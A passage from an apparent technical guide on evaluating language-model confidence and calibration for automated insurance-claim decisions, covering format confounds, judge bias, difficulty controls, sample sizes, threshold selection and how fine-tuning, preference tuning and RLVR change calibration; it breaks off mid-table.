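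The token probability of the same answer can change with the text before it. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured each answer's probability after a bare question and again after the prompt that had produced it. The probability's average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while the self-reports, which didn't change, had an AUROC of 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of prompt clearly reversed which signal looked better. So the insurer should measure the probability under the prompt it uses for real claims.

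The check should also use one definition of that probability throughout. Suppose the model gives 0.40 to "covered", 0.10 to "not" (the start of "not covered") and 0.50 to a line break. The raw probability of "covered" is 0.40, but its share of the probability on permitted verdicts is 0.80. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between the two definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average. Switching can also change how the outputs rank by confidence, because the probability on line breaks and other stray tokens differs from claim to claim.

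### Score the format without using the content

To score validity, a program can check whether the output parses, has every required field, stays within the length limits and has no stray text around it. Each check passed earns one point, so scores range from 0 to 4. The score must not depend on which verdict the output gives.

A program can measure polish by counting headings, bold phrases and words. People can also rate the layout if they see copies with placeholders in place of the names, numbers and verdicts. If the insurer's schema mode forces every output to be valid, the insurer could turn it off for a second run, but that run would test a setup the insurer doesn't use.

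### Mark the verdicts without showing format or confidence

A program should copy each verdict into a plain list, shuffling the two models' verdicts together, and the person marking the list should see only the verdict and the claim file. If the verdicts are fixed labels such as "covered" and "not covered", a program can also mark them. Free-text answers need a reader, and their formatting has to be removed first because both people and automated judges can favour well-presented answers.

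An automated judge can do much of this reading. *Confident in a Confidence Score* gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the question, the reference answer and the answer to mark, and asked for only Yes or No. The insurer can correct for such a judge's mistakes if people mark a sample too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write *s* for the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *α* for the share of wrong answers it accepts, and *q* for the share of all answers it accepts. If the true accuracy is *θ*, then

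$$q = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 80% of all the model's answers, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%.

For this check, the insurer has to estimate *s* and *α* separately for well-formatted and badly formatted outputs. Suppose 70% of the verdicts are right in both groups and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones in both. If it accepts 40% of the wrong verdicts in well-formatted outputs and 20% in badly formatted ones, it will accept 78.5% of the first group and 72.5% of the second, a six-point gap that comes entirely from the judge.

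Estimating those rates takes human marks, so an automated judge may save less work than the insurer hopes. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would need fewer human marks with the correction than with marking a random sample by hand. No pairing would need fewer on a second benchmark, which included images.

### Split open-ended text into checkable claims

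A letter to a customer has no single field to mark. Suppose the model writes, "Your policy covers sudden escape of water, and your pipe burst on 3 March. After your £250 excess, we will pay £1,840." A marker can break this into statements that each contain one fact, then add the facts a correct letter would have included.

| Statement | Where to check it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers sudden escape of water | Policy wording | Right |
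| The pipe burst on 3 March | Plumber's letter | Right |
| The excess is £250 | Policy schedule | Right |
| The insurer owes £1,840 | Final decision | Wrong |
| The pipe had leaked for months | Plumber's letter | Missing |
| The policy excludes gradual leaks | Policy wording | Missing |

Three of the four statements in the letter are right, but the decision is wrong because of what the letter leaves out. So the insurer should grade the decision separately from the statements, and list the required facts before anyone reads the model's letters.

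The jury of the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages, marks explanations in much the same way. It gives points for each answer and for each rule that the explanation should state. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes how jurors applied this scheme to language models in 2026. At least two jurors marked each exam paper independently, without knowing which model wrote it, and settled disagreements by discussion.

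A marker who splits text into statements may reword them, which can change the model's stated confidence. Kim and Kang supplied models with two accepted forms of the same correct answer, and the average stated confidence differed by 0.114. If the insurer wants a confidence for each statement, it should ask the model about its original wording. Statements from one letter also tend to be right or wrong together, so forty statements from ten letters provide less information than forty from forty letters.

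### Compare accuracy by band, then cross the bands

With the marks in place, the insurer computes the accuracy of each confidence band, each format band and each combination of the two. Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims:

| | Well formatted | Badly formatted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 476 of 560 right (85%) | 34 of 40 right (85%) | 510 of 600 right (85%) |
| Low confidence | 132 of 240 right (55%) | 88 of 160 right (55%) | 220 of 400 right (55%) |
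| All | 608 of 800 right (76%) | 122 of 200 right (61%) | 730 of 1,000 right (73%) |

Format makes no difference to accuracy at either level of confidence, even though the bottom row shows a 15-point gap in favor of good format. In this case, an insurer that already has the confidence figure learns nothing more from the format.

Separate averages can't replace this table. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) studied fact-checking scores that give credit only when both the answer and the submitted evidence are right. They measured how much more a better evidence source raised one model's score when the model received longer inputs. Multiplying the separate averages put this extra gain at 0.11 percentage points, while counting claim by claim put it at 1.17, because the averages don't show which claims had both a correct answer and better evidence.

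### Malformed answers marked wrong

Counting malformed answers as wrong makes good formatting look like a predictor of accuracy, and the effect can be large. In the IOL-AI challenge, the automatic scorer compared answers with the official ones by position, so one missing line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Sánchez and colleagues then added a program that removed item labels and formatting marks and unpacked answers written as one line of JSON. On a 100-point scale that combines exact and partial matches, GLM-5.2 rose from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 61.0 to 75.1, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 45.2. Formatting therefore accounted for almost all of the original gap in linguistics scores between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

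Karmakar and Chatterjee found a more extreme case on a multiple-choice science test. Five models averaged 79.6% over four wordings of the prompt, but only 14.2% with a fifth wording, a request for step-by-step reasoning. The average fell because the scorer checked only the first character of each reply, and the replies now began with words such as "The" or "Looking". When the researchers searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", the average was 75.5%.

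The insurer should therefore extract any verdict that a patient human reader would recognize, and keep the full text of every output so that it can repeat the scoring. The extraction rules must not use the correct answer. Chen and Li's more lenient program, for example, accepted any unambiguous variant of a label without consulting the answer key. The insurer can still measure format validity separately by recording whether each original output passed the strict check.

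Some outputs will contain no readable verdict. Dropping them can bias the result. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) warn in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that excluding items which fail a precondition can remove the harder ones. It is safer to report accuracy both without these outputs and with them counted as wrong. If 30 of 200 badly formatted outputs have no verdict and 119 of the other 170 are right, accuracy is 70% without the 30 and 59.5% with them counted as wrong. If well-formatted outputs are 65% accurate, they are less accurate than the badly formatted ones by the first method and more accurate by the second, and the insurer should say so.

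### Difficulty

Hard claims can cause both bad formatting and wrong verdicts. Suppose two handlers sort 1,000 claims into easy and hard before any model runs, and the fine-tuned model produces these results:

| | Well formatted | Badly formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 405 of 450 right (90%) | 45 of 50 right (90%) |
| Hard claims | 100 of 250 right (40%) | 125 of 250 right (50%) |
| All claims | 505 of 700 right (72%) | 170 of 300 right (57%) |

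Across all claims, well-formatted outputs are 15 points more accurate than badly formatted ones. There is no difference among easy claims, and well-formatted outputs are 10 points less accurate among hard claims. The overall figure favors well-formatted outputs because 64% of them come from easy claims, compared with 17% of the badly formatted ones. If each group were split evenly between easy and hard claims, the well-formatted outputs would be 65% accurate and the badly formatted ones 70%.

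Both comparisons are correct. As with confidence, you can use the overall figures to help decide which claims go to staff, but they aren't a reason to prefer the tidier of two outputs for the same hard claim.

The difficulty rating must not depend on whether the fine-tuned model got the claim right. The insurer could use handlers' ratings, the number of documents in the file, or the share of other models that get the claim wrong. A crude rating doesn't fully control for difficulty, because some claims rated "hard" are harder than others. For a stricter comparison, the insurer can run the model ten times on each claim, keep the claims that produced both well and badly formatted outputs, and compare the accuracy of the two groups within each claim.

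### Put confidence, format and difficulty in one regression

Tables become thin when the insurer crosses three things at once. A logistic regression uses all the outputs together. Let *cᵢ* be the confidence of output *i*, *fᵢ* its format score, *dᵢ* the difficulty of its claim, and *pᵢ* the probability that its verdict is right:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c c_i + \beta_f f_i + \beta_d d_i$$

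The left side is the log odds that an output is correct. A positive *β_f* means better-formatted outputs are correct more often than worse-formatted ones with the same confidence and difficulty.

The difficulty example has no confidence values, but it illustrates the other terms. With format alone in the regression, *β_f* is 0.68, so good format nearly doubles the odds of a right verdict. Adding difficulty changes *β_f* to about −0.36, which multiplies the odds by 0.70. This coefficient averages over easy claims, where format makes no difference, and hard claims, where good format goes with more errors. Adding a term *β_fd fᵢdᵢ* lets the effect of format vary with difficulty.

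The confidence coefficient may also shrink when difficulty enters, if the signal works mostly by recognizing hard claims.

If the insurer puts the base and fine-tuned models' outputs into one regression, the regression also needs a term for which model produced each output. Otherwise, if fine-tuning raised both confidence and accuracy, the two will appear linked even if confidence doesn't predict accuracy within either model. Mancoridis and Hitzig met a similar problem when they tested whether models that agree with their own earlier outputs make fewer medical mistakes. Across ten models, with accuracy on a medical benchmark as a control, greater consistency was associated with more mistakes (a coefficient of 1.116). When they gave each model its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.147, which is indistinguishable from zero. The first result reflected differences between models, so consistency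 didn't show where a given model was likely to fail.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each test item is. The insurer could use these estimates instead of handlers' ratings if it has several outputs for every claim.

### How many outputs to label

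The most confident slice matters most but contains the fewest outputs. With 200 labelled outputs, the top tenth is 20. If 18 of those are right, the observed accuracy is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the model is 80% accurate overall, this result isn't enough to conclude that its most confident outputs are more accurate. Even if all 20 were right, the interval would include error rates up to about 16%.

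With 1,000 labelled outputs and 90 of the top 100 right, the interval narrows to about 83–94%. To get an interval of three points either side of 90%, the insurer needs about 400 outputs from the top tenth, which means labelling 4,000 if it samples at random. Measuring differences between groups also takes large samples. In the difficulty example, the 10-point gap among hard claims has a 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points, even with 500 hard claims.

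The insurer can save labels by sampling within confidence bands, since the model supplies confidence for every output at little cost. Say the top band holds 10% of all outputs, and people label 100 outputs from it and 100 from the rest. If 90 and 70 are right, the overall accuracy is not 160 out of 200, or 80%. Each band has to count by its real share of the outputs:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j \hat\theta_j = 0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.70 = 0.72$$

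Here *π_j* is the share of outputs in band *j* and *θ̂_j* is the accuracy of the labelled sample from that band. The estimate doesn't require well-calibrated confidence, because it uses confidence only to divide the outputs into bands.

How to divide the labels among bands depends on what the insurer wants to know. Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, with 200 labels in each. The typical error in overall accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of labels and 2.46 when larger bands got more. Most answers fell in a few bands, so an equal split put too many labels in bands with few answers. But an insurer that cares most about accuracy in a small top band should put extra labels there and accept a less precise overall figure. Choi and colleagues also merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 outputs,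 a sensible minimum.

### Repeated prompts

Testing only one wording of the prompt may give an untypical result. On a sentiment classification test, Karmakar and Chatterjee found a gap of 50 percentage points between the best and worst of four wordings for Mistral-7B, and 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini, a smaller model. If the insurer always uses the same prompt, it can test that prompt alone, but if staff write their own requests, it should test several typical ones.

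Repeated outputs for one claim are not independent evidence. If *n* claims have *m* outputs each and the outcomes for the same claim have a correlation of *ρ*, the information is roughly that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent outputs. Two hundred claims with five runs each give 1,000 outputs, but with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth only about 238. To get an honest interval, the insurer can draw 200 claims at random with replacement, keep all five outputs of each, and recompute the accuracy. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Chen and Li went further and drew whole families of related claims, which would suit the fifty neighbours with the same flood.

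### Missing confidence values

A model may not state a usable confidence when asked. Karmakar and Chatterjee call the share of replies with a readable number the verbal parse rate. On the sentiment test, Mistral-7B's rate was at least 94% under three wordings of the main question and 0.2% under a fourth, although the request for confidence was the same each time. The four rates average 72%, which would suggest a moderate problem with the model when the real cause is one wording. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the lowest rate to 32%.

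They therefore report the parse rate for every combination of model, test and wording, and leave any combination below 80% out of their calibration averages. The insurer should do the same, because the replies that contain a number may not be typical. In Kim and Kang's data, the lowest parse rate, about 90%, came from a model whose long answers often reached the length limit before it had written its confidence. Dropping the replies without a confidence number would remove mainly long answers.

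The insurer can put outputs with no stated confidence in their own band and measure that band's accuracy, since filling in 0 or 0.5 would invent data. It also needs a strict rule for reading the confidence numbers, because "1" could mean 1% or certainty.

### Choose the threshold on one set and test it on another

An insurer that wants to pay some claims automatically must choose a minimum confidence level for doing so. If it picks the level that looks best on its labelled outputs, the accuracy measured there will partly reflect luck. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time at every confidence level, and the insurer examines ten bands of 20 outputs each. There is a more than 80% chance that the measured accuracy will be 95% or higher in at least one band.

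The insurer should therefore divide its labelled claims into two sets, keeping related claims in the same set, and write down its accuracy target before it looks at either. For example, it might want 95% accuracy among automatic payments. In the first set, 300 outputs have confidence above 0.90, and 288 of them (96%) are right, so the insurer fixes the threshold at 0.90. In the second set, 285 of the 310 outputs above that threshold are right. That is 92%, with an interval of about 88% to 94%, so the threshold fails. If the insurer then tries 0.95 on the second set, it is using that set to choose the threshold, and it needs fresh claims to test the new one. Any rescaling of the confidence scores should also be fitted on the first set.

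A threshold that passes the check is valid only for the model and prompt that the insurer tested. Kim and Kang found that the same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. An insurer that edits its prompt but keeps the old threshold could start paying a very different set of claims.

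## Experiments that measure confidence before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's confidence figures, so a threshold that worked for an insurer before may no longer fit. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early public example. According to the *GPT-4 (OpenAI)* entry in Calibration Ledger, an online catalogue of calibration results, OpenAI found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF degraded its calibration.

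That comparison didn't show whether GPT-4's most confident answers were still its most accurate. If training raises confidence by a similar amount for every answer, the model becomes overconfident, but the ranking of its answers by confidence stays the same. Later experiments used open models, whose token probabilities outsiders can read, and some also measured whether the more confident answers were more accurate. The results depend on the type of fine-tuning and, in several cases, on the researchers' scoring method.

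### Six models before and after supervised fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* fine-tuned six models on three tasks. Two of the models, BART and Flan-T5, are small by current standards. The others were Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2 in two sizes (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5-14B. The tasks were translation between English and Afrikaans, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and school maths problems (GSM8K). Each model trained on 7,000 to 10,000 examples until its results on 100 held-back examples stopped improving, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

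The researchers computed 12 confidence scores for every output. Six came from token probabilities, such as the average log probability of the tokens, or their entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Three measured how much the output changed when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout), a method similar to sampling agreement. The last three combined the two approaches.

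The comparison covers 216 combinations of six models, three tasks and 12 confidence scores. PRR, which measures how well a score ranks outputs by quality, was worse after SFT in 112 of them and better in 104. Of the statistically significant changes, 43 were declines and 47 were improvements. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that SFT is about as likely to worsen a confidence score as to improve it.

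### A sign problem in the count

The even split is partly an artefact. Entropy, unlike token probability, is higher when the model is less confident. Since PRR discards the least confident outputs first, an evaluator has to reverse the entropy scores. Otherwise PRR discards the most confident outputs first, and any improvement in the signal appears as a decline.

The results suggest that the researchers did not reverse these scores. For BART on maths, the PRR of average token probability changed by −0.467 and the PRR of entropy by +0.467. An appendix attributes such mirrored values to the sign convention of the scores. This explains the mirroring, but it also means the totals of 112 and 104 add up changes that point in opposite directions.

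With the signs aligned, PRR for BART, Flan-T5 and Llama improves in 71 of 72 translation and question-answering cases and falls in all 36 maths cases. Average token probability needs no sign reversal, so its row can be read as printed for all six models. It improves in 13 of 18 cases and worsens in 5, four of them in maths.

The maths declines look doubtful too. For Gemma 2-9B and Qwen, the appendix lists the maths PRR before SFT as exactly 0.500 or −0.500 for all 12 scores, with no variation between runs. Twelve different scores are very unlikely to rank 1,000 answers equally well. More likely, the models got every problem wrong before SFT, which left nothing to rank, and the software returned a default value. If BART started from the same default, its fall of 0.467 would leave it at 0.033, close to what a random order gives, and the decline would not measure any effect of SFT.

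The researchers caution that an untrained model's outputs may not be attempts at the task, so they also made a fairer comparison, between each model after one pass through the training data (an epoch) and the same model at the end of training. Average token probability ranked outputs better at the end in 15 of 18 cases, including all six in maths, although many of the gains were tiny. All three declines were on SQuAD, where Llama's PRR fell by 0.115 and the other two declines were less than 0.01.

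This experiment doesn't support the view that SFT generally scrambles the order of a model's outputs, but it does show that the order can be unstable during training. PRR dropped by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, and the score that ranked outputs best after five epochs was not always the best after six. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 cases, and in 13 when the researchers held the number of training steps fixed. Stopping when task accuracy levels off therefore doesn't guarantee that confidence will rank outputs well. An insurer should run its check on the exact version of the model it plans to use, because results from a version saved an epoch earlier may not apply.

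### Why confidence and quality drift apart

To see how a ranking goes wrong, the researchers followed individual test items from the first epoch to the last. They called a change concordant if confidence and quality both rose or both fell. If confidence rose while quality fell, the model had become relatively overconfident on that item, and in the reverse case relatively underconfident. The model that came to deny that lightning strikes twice had become relatively overconfident. These are some of the results for average token probability:

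| Model and task | Concordant | Relatively overconfident | Relatively underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, SQuAD | 85% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, SQuAD | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| Gemma 2-9B, translation | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, translation | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Flan-T5, translation | 17% | 2% | 80% |

Five of the six models tended to be overconfident; the exception was Flan-T5. The researchers also found that average token probability rose over the epochs for most outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. Such a rise harms calibration, but it harms the ranking of outputs by confidence only if some outputs rise faster than others. This may be why overconfidence was common in this experiment while declines in PRR were not. Llama on SQuAD had both, with half its outputs becoming relatively overconfident and the largest fall in PRR.

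The team then looked at pairs of outputs in which the better one had the higher confidence at one epoch but the lower confidence at the next. Either the confidence ranking had reversed or the quality ranking had. Confidence reversals were the more common cause in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and task. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and maths, up to 99.9% of these reversals involved an output whose confidence changed while its quality stayed the same. A maths answer that stays wrong keeps the same quality score, so any change in its confidence counts towards this figure, which makes the figure less striking.

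A model's confidence may depend on how closely an input resembles the training data rather than on the quality of the output. The researchers measured how close each test item was to its nearest training example and compared this with the model's confidence. For BART, the association was between 0.12 and 0.32 on maths over ten epochs, and between 0.10 and 0.21 on SQuAD. Flan-T5 showed no such link on maths, and the links in translation were mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. Resemblance therefore has a real but small influence in some models. This could matter to an insurer assessing the burst-pipe claim. The archive is full of burst pipes that the policy covered, so a model might give "covered" a high probability because the claim looks familiar, even though the plumber's letter makes this one different.

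The dropout scores seemed to show underconfidence instead. Using the score based on variation in wording, the researchers classed 54% of BART's translations and 61% of Flan-T5's as relatively underconfident. But the appendix lists this score among those for which a higher value means *less* confidence. If the researchers didn't reverse it here either, then quality and confidence rose together for these translations, and they should not have been classed as underconfident.

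As a practical test, they fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases, and this count has the same sign problem. Average token probability did better after training in four of the six models, but its final AUROCs ranged only from 0.465 for Llama, which is below chance, to 0.639 for BART. Small differences mean little because the full dataset has only 817 questions, and the team removed some before splitting the rest for training and testing. The more important result is that token probability was a poor guide to accuracy both before and after SFT on these questions, which invite confident mistakes.

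### Examples the model already knows

The choice of training examples also matters. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on what it already knows makes it overconfident. They asked Llama3-8B each question in a multiple-choice science dataset several times and sorted the questions by how well it answered them. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown questions to entirely known ones, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each.

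Calibration got worse as a set contained more known examples, both on questions from the same dataset and on two other tests. Even going from no known examples to one in five made it worse. Accuracy did not follow this pattern.

The training curves suggest why. On known examples, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but confidence kept climbing, because the training loss keeps falling as long as the probability of the recorded answer moves closer to 1. On unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the model trained on known examples. That model's mean confidence was above 85% for both, and its AUROC after 600 steps was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown examples.

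For an insurer, the known examples would be claims for stolen bicycles with receipts, which the base model could already decide. Deleting such examples doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang, Shi and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on another. Deleting them may also conflict with advice on avoiding false statements, since Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024, as Wang, Shi and colleagues note, that fine-tuning on new knowledge can lead a model to make them. Both findings can hold, because one concerns how many errors a model makes and the other how confident it is in them, but a developer who acts on only one may worsen the other problem.

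Confidence can also rise on material that isn't in the fine-tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* describes tests in 29 and 42 languages. After SFT on data from widely used languages, models also became significantly more confident in languages with little training data, but their accuracy in those languages improved slightly or not at all. An insurer that trains a model on English claims could likewise see its confidence rise on the few claims it receives in Welsh, with little or no gain in accuracy.

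### Temperature scaling and training with a penalty

The standard repair for overconfidence after SFT is temperature scaling, which works on the finished model. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score *sⱼ* for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number *T*:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/T)}$$

A value of *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities, and developers choose the value that gives the best calibration on held-out labelled outputs. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The ranking of outputs by confidence also stays the same when there are only two options, but it can change when there are more. For example, a model might give its top answer 0.55 on one question, with 0.15 for each of three other options, and 0.52 on another question, with 0.48 for the only other option. With *T* = 2, the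 top answers' probabilities become 0.39 and 0.51, which reverses their order.

Wang, Shi and colleagues intervene during training instead. Their method, CogCalib, adds a penalty on confidence, but only for examples the model already knows:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I \cdot \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss, *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and *I* is 1 for a known example and 0 for an unknown one. Testing the model on every example several times during training would be slow, so CogCalib treats an example as known if the model already gives the recorded answer a high enough probability. It updates this cutoff during training. The faster method agreed with the slower one on about 99% of multiple-choice examples and 84% of open-ended ones. One version of the penalty is label smoothing, which sets the target for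 the right answer slightly below 1 and divides the remainder among the other options, so the model no longer gets the lowest loss by being certain.

On multiple-choice tasks, CogCalib reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 65% on average compared with plain SFT, and by 56% compared with temperature scaling. The researchers report that it maintained accuracy and that the finished model needs no extra computation. But a lower ECE doesn't establish a better ranking. The penalty applies to the kind of example the model knows best, and if it lowers confidence on easy claims more than on hard ones, it could make the two harder to tell apart.

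### Preference tuning

In preference tuning, the training signal can push a model towards extreme probabilities. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched the raters would give A 70% of the probability it divides between the two. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe how RLHF and DPO tend to overshoot this share and move nearly all the probability to A, an effect known as preference collapse. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the four letters, whether or not that letter is right.

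They studied four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, three tuned with DPO and one, Vicuna, that they class as tuned with RLHF. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. The models' ECE on a mixture of three question sets ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. These figures can't show how common poor calibration is, because the team picked the models for it. They left out the official version of Llama 3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent.

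Xiao and colleagues then compared four repairs. Besides temperature scaling and label smoothing, they tested two of their own, both of which train the model further on 3,000 questions with known answers. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) uses only the answer letters. Regularized CFT trains on the text of the questions too and adds a penalty for miscalibration. To compute the penalty, it sorts the questions into ten bins by confidence, measures accuracy in each bin and pulls the model's top probability towards that accuracy. The results below are ECE followed by accuracy, on new questions from the same three sets:

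| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | Regularized CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195, 62.3% | 0.113, 62.3% | 0.190, 63.7% | 0.024, 64.1% | 0.090, 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 43.4% | 0.060, 43.4% | 0.122, 45.2% | 0.038, 44.8% | 0.047, 60.2% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156, 62.1% | 0.067, 62.1% | 0.101, 68.1% | 0.054, 66.1% | 0.099, 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 63.3% | 0.080, 63.3% | 0.187, 64.8% | 0.065, 65.1% | 0.098, 83.0% |

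CFT gave the lowest ECE in every row and did not reduce accuracy. Its name is a little misleading because the reported version is ordinary SFT on the correct letters. The researchers left out an explicit calibration penalty after finding that it made little difference at this stage. So a short round of SFT improved the calibration of models that preference tuning had left overconfident. This is evidence against a simple rule that SFT makes models overconfident, and it suggests that the effect depends a good deal on the starting point and the amount of training.

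The advantage was smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that none of the repairs had used. Temperature scaling was slightly better than CFT for Llama (0.068 against 0.069) and clearly better for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033), but much worse for the other two models. Label smoothing did lower accuracy on this test, from 78.1% to 71.2% for Llama and from 75.7% to 70.0% for Mistral. The large accuracy gains from regularized CFT mostly did not carry over. Llama gained 21 points on the familiar question sets but only about 2 on ARC-Challenge.

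To explain when calibration has a price, Xiao and colleagues define a threshold *a\**, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. They prove that for any accuracy *a*, some model exists whose ECE is at most

$$2\,|a^* - a|$$

A model can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but by definition only below the threshold. The paper places the preference-tuned models below the threshold and the models after regularized CFT above it, but nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real network. The threshold also matters less to a user than it may seem, because an insurer, for example, can leave every verdict unchanged and correct the confidence figures afterwards. It faces the trade-off between accuracy and calibration only if it wants good verdicts and good raw probabilities from the same training run.

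In one side experiment, a model trained with only the miscalibration penalty drifted towards random guessing and reached an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero at 25% accuracy. When trained only on questions and answers, the model reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated.

One of the main results in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) supports Xiao and colleagues' finding that preference tuning harms calibration. With one way of extracting confidence, which the paper calls the choice method, and a strict measure of calibration error, alignment harmed calibration for every model on every task. The researchers attribute this uniform result to that combination of method and measure. The ranking of the models by how much they changed was also nearly the same across tasks. Because the models were built in similar ways, the researchers attribute the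 differences between them to the data and algorithms used to align them. If they are right, knowing that a model was preference-tuned is not enough to predict how its calibration will change.

Both studies measure calibration error, so neither result shows whether a preference-tuned model's most confident answers are still its most accurate.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both calibration and order for RLVR in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a common form of RLVR. In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem (eight in this study), and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

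During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A confidence threshold of 0.90 that held back many outputs before training would let nearly all of them through afterwards.

The researchers conclude that RLVR damages calibration, and as evidence they cite a rise in calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. That measure is positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Ordinary ECE went *down*. Averaged over the five maths tests, it was 0.311 before training and 0.263 after, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. (The paper prints the second ECE average as 0.248, but its five separate figures give 0.263.)

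Some of the paper's numbers don't fit its definitions. The formula for PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, and none of the terms are negative, so PCE can't exceed ECE. Yet after training, PCE is higher on all five tests, perhaps because the researchers divided by the number of outputs in the overconfident bins instead of by the total. The paper also defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a solution. Over hundreds of tokens that product would normally be tiny, so the average of 0.88 probably comes from some kind of per-token average, which depends more on the routine steps of a solution than on its final answer.

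Average confidence rose by about 10 percentage points and accuracy by 11, according to a rough calculation that doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The gap between them therefore hardly changed, and the model was badly overconfident both before and after RLVR.

RLVR had mixed effects on AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. On the maths tests, average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.776 to 0.749, with declines on four of the five. (The paper gives the first average as 0.796, which again doesn't match its separate figures.) But in a parallel experiment on programming tasks, AUROC rose on all three tests: from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. In this one model, RLVR raised confidence almost to its maximum, but confidence remained linked to accuracy.

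### Separating the confidence objective from the reasoning objective

Ma and colleagues offer two arguments for why RLVR leads to overconfidence and why attempts to fix it tend to reduce accuracy. One is that a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single right solution. This is too strong, since a model that spread its probability over several right solutions would earn the same reward. Still, the reward never penalizes certainty. That certainty may be justified on the training problems, but the model can carry it over to new problems that it gets wrong.

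Their other argument concerns the direction of training. Let *R* be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, let *φ* be the confidence attached to a solution, and let *c* be the model's average confidence on the problem. If *ℓ* is the calibration loss, the overlap between the update that most improves accuracy and the update that most improves calibration is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\operatorname{Cov}(R, \varphi)$$

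For an overconfident model, raising *c* increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If confident solutions are right more often than others, the covariance is positive and the overlap is negative. The two updates then conflict, because calibration training makes the confident solutions less probable even though they are more likely to be right.

The researchers compared several repairs with plain GRPO. RLCR adds a Brier penalty to the reward, as described earlier, and CCGSPG adjusts GRPO's training signal according to token-probability confidence. A third option leaves the trained model alone and fits a separate small classifier that predicts correctness from token statistics. In the researchers' own method, DCPO, the model writes its solution and then a confidence figure. The solution's tokens receive the reward for correctness and the figure's tokens a reward for calibration, so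 neither reward alters the training of the other part. The results on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths contest for school students, were:

| Training | Confidence signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | Token probability | 27.5% | 0.461 | 0.750 |
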